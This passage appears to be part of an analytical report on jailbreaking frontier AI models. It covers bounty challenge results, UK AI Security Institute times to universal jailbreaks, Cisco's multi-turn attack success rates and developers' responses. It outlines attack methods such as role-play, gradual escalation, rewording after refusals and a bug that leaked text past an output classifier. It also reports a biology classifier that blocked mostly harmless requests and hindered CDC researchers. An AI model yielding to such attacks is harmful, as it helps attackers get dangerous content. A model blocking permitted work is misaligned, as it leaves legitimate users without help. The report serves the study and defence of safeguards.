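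The challenge was easier than a real attack in other ways, as Anthropic pointed out. Participants learned immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while someone making a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also did not change the classifiers during the week, to give participants a fixed target. On a live service, it could have investigated the accounts that kept triggering the classifiers and fixed the weaknesses their users found.

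Anthropic gives 339 as both the number of participants and the number who passed the first question, so it seems to have counted only people who passed that question. If so, everyone it counted got at least one forbidden answer, but only about 1% got all eight. A launch-week screenshot usually shows the equivalent of passing the first question.

### How the assumptions fail

The rate of discovery in the public challenge was not constant. If the four people who passed all eight questions had been equally likely to finish on any of the seven days, the chance that all four would finish in the last two was

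(2/7)^4 ≈ 0.007

or less than 1%. The simplest explanation is that participants learned how the classifiers behaved and built on what had partly worked. Money may have helped too, because Anthropic announced its prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 only on the third day. If the company had closed the challenge after five days, it could have reported a second test without a universal jailbreak. A released model stays available for months, so attackers have much longer to learn than the participants in a short bounty do.

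Assuming equal skill could make the estimate too high or too low. Most people who try to jailbreak a new model are less skilled than invited red-teamers, so 30 is probably too high as an average for a random crowd. But a few exceptional attackers can matter more than everyone else combined. The UK AI Security Institute's testers needed about seven hours to break one well-protected system. If only ten people in a crowd of 10,000 worked at that speed for an hour each, together they would find one or two universal jailbreaks, even if the other 9,990 found nothing.

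Attempts aren't independent either, because people copy each other. Ten thousand people who paste the same famous prompt have tried only one idea, so they will find far fewer different jailbreaks than ten thousand independent attempts would. But once someone posts a working prompt, anyone can use it, so the number of other jailbreaks hardly matters.

Members of the public also have an advantage over contestants because they can copy each other's attacks. Someone competing for a prize has a reason to keep a half-working trick private, but hobbyists on Discord can pool theirs. One person's way past the input filter may be what another needs. Public attacks also carry over from one model to the next. FAR.AI found that a jailbreak written for an older DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor.

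These failures make 30 unreliable as a forecast, but the calculation still shows how little a result of zero can rule out, even when every assumption favours the developer's testing.

### Differences between the tested and released systems

Pre-launch testers often attack a system that differs from the one the public gets. *Constitutional Classifiers++* thanks the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and FAR.AI for attacking "various versions" of its newer classifiers. Testing several versions is a sensible way to improve a product, but hours spent attacking a discarded version are weaker evidence about the final one.

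GPT-5.5 is a clearer case. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the Institute could not verify how well the final version worked. The updates may well have stopped the jailbreak, but the strongest outside evidence about GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards concerned a version that OpenAI had since changed.

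Attackers can also bypass the safeguard that the developer is testing. One report in the Constitutional Classifiers bounty at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but it resulted from a software error that sent participants up to 128 more tokens (roughly 100 words) after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count it because the classifier had worked. That is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but an attacker would still have received the extra text. The researchers rightly concluded that red-teamers should test the surrounding software as well as the classifiers.

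The rules of a bounty also determine what its participants look for. Anthropic's programme on the bounty platform HackerOne accepts applicants and pays for universal jailbreaks of the company's classifiers. Participants therefore have little reason to spend time on narrow jailbreaks or on subjects the classifiers don't cover, and a report of "no universal jailbreaks" is not evidence about either. Hobbyists aren't bound by such rules, so they can pick whichever subject is easiest to jailbreak, and the result looks just as striking on X.

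The time needed to jailbreak a model can vary greatly by subject. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies described attacks on a single model that took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. He thought this difference explained much of the public confusion. A developer can accurately report strong protection in a system card, and users can still post toxic output from the same model soon afterwards.

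Many launch-week jailbreaks are therefore of a kind that pre-launch testers did not really miss. OpenAI had already published failure rates for known jailbreaks, so it did not take thousands of hours to discover that GPT-5 might describe a petrol bomb. Testing is most likely to miss something important in the protected subjects, where a developer may rely on how many hours testers spent without finding a jailbreak.

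### The UK AI Security Institute's times

The Institute (AISI) tests models before and after release, and it measures safeguards by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. This is more informative than counting the hours testers spend without finding one, because the experts nearly always find one. Davies said his team had jailbroken every model it had tried to test.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two leading systems that came out six months apart. An expert using a publicly known attack needed ten minutes to get the first system to answer requests about biological misuse. Getting answers from the second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

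AISI did not name the systems, so the gap may partly reflect a difference between two developers rather than progress over six months. It also warned that a model's willingness to answer does not show that the answers are accurate or that a novice could use them. It expected a novice to need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack.

AISI found in seven hours what 183 people could not find in more than 3,000 partly because its team attacks models for a living and has two years of accumulated techniques. The team may also get inside information, as it did when OpenAI gave it non-public details of GPT-5's monitors. The tests also defined success differently. AISI looks for a high rate of compliance with harmful requests, while Anthropic's bounty required detailed answers to all ten questions. The bounty's prototype, which refused so much, may also have been harder to break than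 the systems AISI compared. Together, the two results suggest that hours of testing are not comparable from one test to another.

AISI also found that more capable models are not much more robust. In data from a public competition it ran with Gray Swan, capability on a science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness between models (*R*² = 0.097). Davies attributed the improvement he had seen to companies' investment in classifiers and extra training. A new model therefore won't be well protected just because it is more capable, and its developer has to build and test its protection again.

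### Cisco's multi-turn tests

Many safety figures published at launch come from tests that use single messages. For example, the outside partner that found no harmful cyber answers from Fable 5 sent one message at a time. Cisco's researchers have measured how much such tests can miss.

Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco report dated 27 May, tested 15 closed models from five companies. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts, and across all the models they made 6,986 attacks within longer conversations, where the attacker could adapt to each reply. The attackers used role-play, rewording after a refusal and gradual escalation. These are the attack success rates for some of the models:

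| Model | Single message | Several messages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 look almost equally safe when they receive single messages, but GPT-5.4 fails more than twice as often in longer conversations. A customer who compared only single-message scores would miss this. Nova 2 Lite and Amazon's two other models, by contrast, fail less often in longer conversations. The most surprising contrast is between the two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast, which differ only in whether the user has switched on reasoning. A developer that tests one setting can't assume that its results hold for the other.

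Conley and Chang tested the models without the filters and system prompts that a finished product would have, and they deliberately included prompts that tend to succeed. Their success rates are a fair way to compare models under attack, but they don't show how often an attack on ChatGPT or Claude would work. Most of the subjects also had little to do with weapons. Hate speech, profanity and specialized advice produced the most failures in single messages.

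The 88% figure that circulated in July 2026 is almost certainly not a success rate for questions about biological weapons. Constantin reported it alongside Cisco's finding that chatbots gave up information about biological weapons within five turns. But 88% matches the result for Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning in the May report, which is about harmful requests in general. The Wall Street Journal's account of the biological weapons finding named ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, not Grok.

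The five-turn finding is still significant without a percentage. If the answers were as dangerous as the Journal's account implies, ordinary-looking conversations got past the safeguards on the subject these three companies protect most heavily. But a model can give some information about a biological weapon without giving a long series of detailed, correct answers. Digital Trends, which also retold the Journal's story, describes the answers only as "potentially dangerous" and quotes no expert on what Cisco obtained. Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's AI threat research, told the Journal that no model can be completely protected against a very persistent user. AISI's record supports her, though she works for a company that sells protection.

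### Whether the effort is rising

For biological weapons, jailbreaking the best-protected closed models is taking more effort. AISI's jailbreaking times rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours. FAR.AI needed about 40 person-hours for its general method against Claude Opus 4's biological filters, and in July 2026 it found no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol that would cost less than an estimated $14,000. The testers used different methods, so these figures don't form a single trend line, but they all suggest rising effort.

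An informal estimate from online discussions of AI safety is that someone can jailbreak basically any model with roughly ten hours of effort. The person who offered it called it a current belief, not a measurement. The estimate roughly matches AISI's results on biology up to late 2025. It is much too high for subjects without special protection, where AISI needed only about ten minutes, and probably too low for Fable 5's biological safeguards, at least for a universal jailbreak. The effort varies so much by subject that a single number per model leaves out most of what an attacker or a regulator would want to know.

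Cyber safeguards seem to have improved after biological ones did, though the evidence is thinner. In its report, which used data up to October 2025, AISI found much less progress outside biological misuse. By 2026 it needed six hours to jailbreak GPT-5.5 for cyber misuse, compared with the ten minutes Davies had given for non-biological requests to an earlier model. It found a single-message jailbreak of Fable 5 within hours but needed days to extend it to long agentic work. By then both developers had added safeguards specifically against cyber misuse, which fits Davies's view that investment explains the difference.

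Other subjects show little sign of a similar rise. Developers have less reason to use classifiers for fraud, harassment or manipulation, where harmful requests are harder to distinguish from legitimate ones and a single answer does less damage. Persuasion worked better on Fable 5.1 than on its predecessor for requests about white-collar crime and psychological manipulation. Open-weight models have improved least.

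The times also don't include the risk of detection, which AISI and FAR.AI don't face. A jailbreak that takes longer to find may therefore give more protection than the extra hours suggest, if the developer is actually monitoring for attacks.

Davies expects attackers to keep improving as well. Each time defenders made progress, his team developed more sophisticated attacks, and he thought the field was "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries. AISI expects models with any given ability to become cheaper to build, so that dangerous abilities eventually reach people who won't safeguard them. It argues that good safeguards on the leading models, even if they don't prevent all misuse, delay that point and give governments and other defenders time to prepare.

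How much time they gain depends on the least protected model that is good enough for the attacker's purpose. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* put the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at under $300 each, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held out in the same month under the same conditions. An attacker who can get what he needs from Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro has no reason to spend $14,000 on the others.

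## What developers did after a public jailbreak

Developers have responded to public jailbreaks by disputing the finding, blocking the reported technique, widening what a classifier flags, banning accounts, paying for private reports and rewording their claims. Disputing a finding or rewording a claim does not change the model. The other responses make misuse harder to varying degrees, usually with some downside for legitimate users or researchers.

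### Disputing the finding or blocking the technique

Anthropic disputed Pliny's jailbreak of Fable 5 and announced no change to the model. If the account it gave SecurityWeek was right, little needed fixing. Anthropic conceded that users could talk the model out of a refusal, but it relied on its classifiers to address that weakness.

The denial didn't settle the public argument either. In Schneier on Security, Schneier still treated the cyber restriction as broken, though he may have had Amazon's finding in mind. Moonshot's late reply to Mindgard cited its models' refusal rate but likewise didn't fix anything.

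Anthropic blocked the technique Amazon reported, but such fixes help only a little because variants may still work. OpenAI had recognised this difficulty in its older bounty terms on Bugcrowd, a platform for reporting software flaws, which excluded jailbreaks because model safety problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

Developers can usually fix a software flaw by correcting particular lines of code, which stops every attack that depends on it. A jailbreak exploits habits the model learned from an enormous amount of text, so the developer can only train the model or a classifier on examples and hope the training also works against attacks it didn't include. Anthropic generates synthetic variants of a reported jailbreak, which should extend the repair to similar wordings, though probably not to an entirely new kind of attack.

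A narrow repair is still worth making quickly, because most people who use a public jailbreak copy it. Blocking the published prompt stops those who can only paste it, but may not stop skilled attackers. In SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, Etay Maor of the security vendor Cato Networks described safeguards as "speed bumps rather than barricades", because the dangerous capability remains in the underlying model.

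### Widening the classifier: Fable 5 and biology

A developer can stop more variants of a jailbreak by making a classifier block everything near the dangerous subject. Anthropic did this with Fable 5 before anyone had jailbroken it. The company wrote in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it "intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked". A user who asked about a blood test could get an answer from the weaker Opus 4.8 instead.

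Most requests that such a classifier blocks will be harmless, even if it is fairly accurate, because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose one biology request in 1,000 is dangerous, and the classifier catches 99% of these but also blocks 5% of the harmless ones. The share of blocked requests that are dangerous is then

(0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.02

so about 98 of every 100 users it blocks have done nothing wrong. These numbers are invented, and Anthropic's classifier was much broader than this one at launch.

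On 7 August, Anthropic announced that it had rewritten the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate allowed from blocked content. It described benign uses in more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data produced from the rules. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. If the new version misses no more dangerous requests than the old one, about 85% or more of the biology fallbacks at launch were false positives by Anthropic's later standard.

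| Date | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June, Fable 5 launch | Almost all queries went to Opus 4.8 | Larger safety margin than in any earlier Anthropic launch |
| 1 July, Fable 5 returns | No change announced | New classifier, which blocks more harmless coding requests |
| 7 August, classifier update | About 85% fewer fallbacks | No change announced |
| 1 September, Fable 5.1 launch | 85% fewer interventions | Roughly 60% fewer per session for some users |

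Anthropic defends the broad version by saying it would otherwise have had to hold Fable 5 back for weeks or months. This argument is fairly strong, because people with biology questions still had Opus 4.8, as they would have during a delay, and everyone else got the new model sooner. It is weaker for customers who had paid for Fable 5 and expected to use it for biology.

The update mostly helps with everyday questions, such as interpreting lab results or understanding symptoms. Fable 5 still passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, now Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

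It is unclear how the narrower classifier affects jailbreaks. Anthropic wrote that it had verified that the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but gave no attack success rate. FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 dates from mid-July, so it applies to the earlier, broader classifier. Anthropic described reducing false positives both by training the classifier to draw finer distinctions, which need not help attackers, and by moving its boundary closer to harmful requests, which leaves less room for error.

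### The CDC researchers and Fable 5.1

Blocking legitimate biology work can also endanger people. Digital Trends, summarizing a Wall Street Journal investigation, reported that Claude's restrictions had interfered with researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were trying to work with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak.

Digital Trends doesn't identify the Claude model, describe what it refused or say how long the problem lasted, so the case can't be attributed specifically to Fable 5's classifier. It also isn't clear that the researchers' work suffered much. But the August update would probably not have helped them, because Fable 5 still passes some subjects, including virology, to a weaker model.

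Anthropic verifies who such users are and then relaxes its safeguards for them. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to several Claude models with more permissive rules for biology. This is better than a single boundary for everyone, because a question that is routine from a CDC virologist can be alarming from an anonymous account. However, researchers who haven't enrolled before an outbreak would have to apply in the middle of one, and an attacker could try to steal or borrow a verified account.

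Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, loosened the safeguards further. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, medical and biology questions would trigger 85% fewer interventions, and some users would see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The biology figure matches the one from August, so it probably describes the same reduction. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

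Commercial pressure therefore pushes developers to narrow their classifiers soon after launch, when jailbreakers are still at work. The cybersecurity change may have slightly weakened protection. Franco's cyber attacks succeeded slightly more often on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5, though his newer attacking model could also explain the difference.

### Banning accounts

Banning the person who posts a launch-week jailbreak does little good, because that person is rarely the main danger. Banning Pliny would leave his prompts in circulation, and anyone could still run them on a downloaded model. Bans make more sense against people who need a developer's service for a long project.

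In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude thwarted bioweapon research from state-sponsored actors* describes five cases from the company's threat report. In one, users wanted help with a grant application for research to make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous, to be done at a military facility.

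Anthropic banned those accounts and informed government authorities, but the same people repeatedly tried to reach Claude again through services that keep no record of conversations. They had also used a platform that disguised where its traffic came from. According to *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026), the user in this case turned to less restricted models after Claude refused. The ban didn't end the project, though it may have slowed these people down and kept them from using a better model.

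Leong also reports that Anthropic limited suspicious accounts to older models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. This does less harm than a ban if the suspicion is wrong, which matters because vaccine researchers ask many of the same questions as people working on weapons. It also gives the user less reason to open a new account.

All of these measures require the developer to see what users are doing. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule applies even when customers reach Fable 5 through other companies, so it should stop users from avoiding monitoring through services that keep no records. Business customers disliked giving up that privacy. Anthropic introduced safeguards with Fable 5.1 that it said would give these customers equivalent privacy protection while still letting the company police malicious use, though Axios doesn't explain how they work.

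### Bounty programmes and their terms

Developers prefer to learn of jailbreaks privately rather than from posts on X, and they offer bounties to encourage private reporting. The largest bounties are only for universal jailbreaks in biology.

| Programme | What wins the top reward | Top reward |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 (September 2025) | One prompt that answers all ten biological and chemical questions | $25,000 |
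| Anthropic, ongoing (terms of March 2026) | A new universal jailbreak that gives detailed answers to a set of biological questions | $35,000 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | One prompt that answers all five biological questions | $25,000, raised to $50,000 in July |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 onwards (July 2026) | A universal jailbreak that defeats OpenAI's set biology challenge | $50,000 |

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) asked for researchers with experience in AI red-teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk. Participants had to apply or be invited, and they had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Testing began on 16 September, 40 days after GPT-5 came out, so people who attacked the model in launch week could not have done so through the programme. Winning prompts had to work in a new chat without setting off moderation. OpenAI also offered $10,000 to the first team to answer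 all ten questions using several prompts, and smaller sums for partial success.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) had similar terms but half as many questions. In July, OpenAI (2026) made it a permanent private programme that moves to each new leading model, and doubled the reward. Anthropic's top reward has also grown, from $15,000 in August 2024 to $35,000.

The higher rewards may reflect greater difficulty. At FAR.AI's minimum of $14,000 for a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol, a researcher would need at least a 28% chance of winning $50,000 to break even:

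14,000 / 50,000 = 0.28

The true cost could be well above FAR.AI's minimum, which would raise the required chance. The bounties therefore suit people who enjoy the work, want a good relationship with the developer or have other income from it.

Most of the jailbreaks that made news at launch would not earn a bounty. OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March that covers problems such as an attacker hijacking someone else's AI agent but excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI's examples of excluded jailbreaks were a model using rude language or returning information that is easy to find with a search engine. A Molotov recipe from GPT-5 would almost certainly be excluded too. Anthropic's biology programme would reject a sarin jailbreak because sarin is a chemical weapon and the programme's questions are about biological threats.

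*Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025), a Future of Life Institute comparison of seven companies, found that Google excluded jailbreaks from its programme for reporting AI abuse and that DeepSeek had no bug bounty.

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the developers for such narrow terms. It reports that OpenAI's safety programme had rewarded six reports in total, and that recent payments averaged $250, the minimum. The essay suggests the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust, but outsiders can't check because OpenAI doesn't publish what it accepts or rejects. The essay also objects that a flaw must be reproducible at least half the time, but this criticism is overstated because OpenAI applied that rule only to attacks that hijack a user's agent.

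### Secrecy and the people who publish instead

Participants in Anthropic's biology programme may say they took part, but they need the company's consent to publish a jailbreak, even one it has already fixed. They cannot reveal the test questions, details of the classifiers or who else took part. In ordinary software security, by contrast, researchers commonly publish a flaw once the company has had time to repair it.

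There is good reason to be stricter with jailbreaks that unlock biological-weapons information, because a fixed jailbreak may work again with small changes, or on another company's model, and nobody can withdraw it once it is public. The drawback is that outsiders learn the results only from the developer. If participants in the bounty on Fable 5 signed similar terms, for example, none of them could have publicly disputed Anthropic's statement that over 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak.

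Some well-known jailbreakers refuse these terms. In Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*, the notes to a podcast interview, Pliny explains why he didn't take part in a $30,000 bounty from Anthropic. The sum matches the combined $10,000 and $20,000 prizes that the company added to its public challenge in February 2025. He and BT6, a group of 28 hackers that he leads, wanted the data from such contests to be public and refused to join closed ones. They also regard guardrails as "security theater", so they have little interest in helping a developer strengthen them.

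Pliny also complained about faulty software, bad automated judging and changing rules in Anthropic's challenge. VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* partly supports the software complaint, reporting an interface bug that let participants, including Pliny, move through the levels without jailbreaking the model. Pliny could reasonably be annoyed at having wasted his time, even if Anthropic had good reason not to count those results.

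Publishing can also cost a jailbreaker money. Gülen thought that Pliny had probably hurt his chances in OpenAI's $500,000 challenge by posting his gpt-oss jailbreak on X instead of submitting it. But a public post brings immediate credit and lets others test the claim. By then, more than 10,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had starred, or bookmarked, Pliny's collection of jailbreak prompts. For someone whose reputation brings in paid work, public credit may be worth more than an uncertain prize that requires keeping quiet.

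Anthropic gives accepted bounty participants free access to a copy of its latest protected model for authorised attacks. A hobbyist who tries the same attacks from an ordinary account may be mistaken for a real attacker and banned.

### The HackerOne programme for Fable 5

Anthropic's biology bounty did not cover cybersecurity findings like Amazon's. On 30 June, when the government lifted its controls, Anthropic announced a separate programme on HackerOne, where security researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anthropic did not promise a reward in the announcement. Unlike the biology bounty, the programme accepts jailbreaks that aren't universal.

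Anthropic also said it was creating a team "to provide 24/7 monitoring of key jailbreak submission channels". For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks, it promised to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it had confirmed the severity. It also promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards for testing. If this arrangement had existed in early June, officials might have heard about Amazon's technique from Anthropic, along with a plan to fix it.

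Anthropic promised to watch for reports but set no deadline for confirming a report or fixing the problem. That is still more than Mindgard got from Moonshot. The team's value will depend on whether people who find jailbreaks report them through the official channels. Those most likely to post on X in launch week have often declined to do so.

### Whether launch claims became more careful

Anthropic's wording has at times become less cautious. In May 2025 it described Claude Opus 4's new safeguards as "narrowly focused", and limited them to biological weapons in a footnote. In June 2026 it introduced Fable 5 as a model "that we've made safe for general use", although it put several warnings about jailbreaks further down the post.

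Three weeks later, after the government's order and two weeks of negotiations, Anthropic wrote that it had given Fable 5 strong safeguards "to make it safer for general use". "Safer" is a comparison, so it is easier to defend than "safe". Anthropic also told readers to expect many minor jailbreaks and some narrow harmful ones. At launch it had warned only that it probably couldn't prevent every universal jailbreak.

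But the change in wording may have been unintentional. Anthropic kept "safe for general use" in the launch post after Fable 5 returned, even though it had edited the post for another reason on the first day. It also made a new categorical claim on 30 June, writing that Fable 5 "provides no such unique offensive capabilities" as those of Mythos 5. A single jailbreak would disprove this claim if it got Fable 5 to find a flaw that no other widely available model could find.

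Anthropic's wording became less clear with Fable 5.1. The company announced on X that it had "improved our safeguards", which Axios explains meant that users would trigger them less often. Many readers would take the phrase to mean that the model was harder to jailbreak, but Franco's results suggest it was easier.

OpenAI's headline safety claims have tended to be comparisons, and they have become harder to test. Its 2023 claim about GPT-4 included a number, 82%, that someone with the same test could check. OpenAI later wrote that GPT-5 "advances the frontier on safety" and that GPT-5.5 had its "strongest set of safeguards to date". It did publish detailed test results in the GPT-5 system card.
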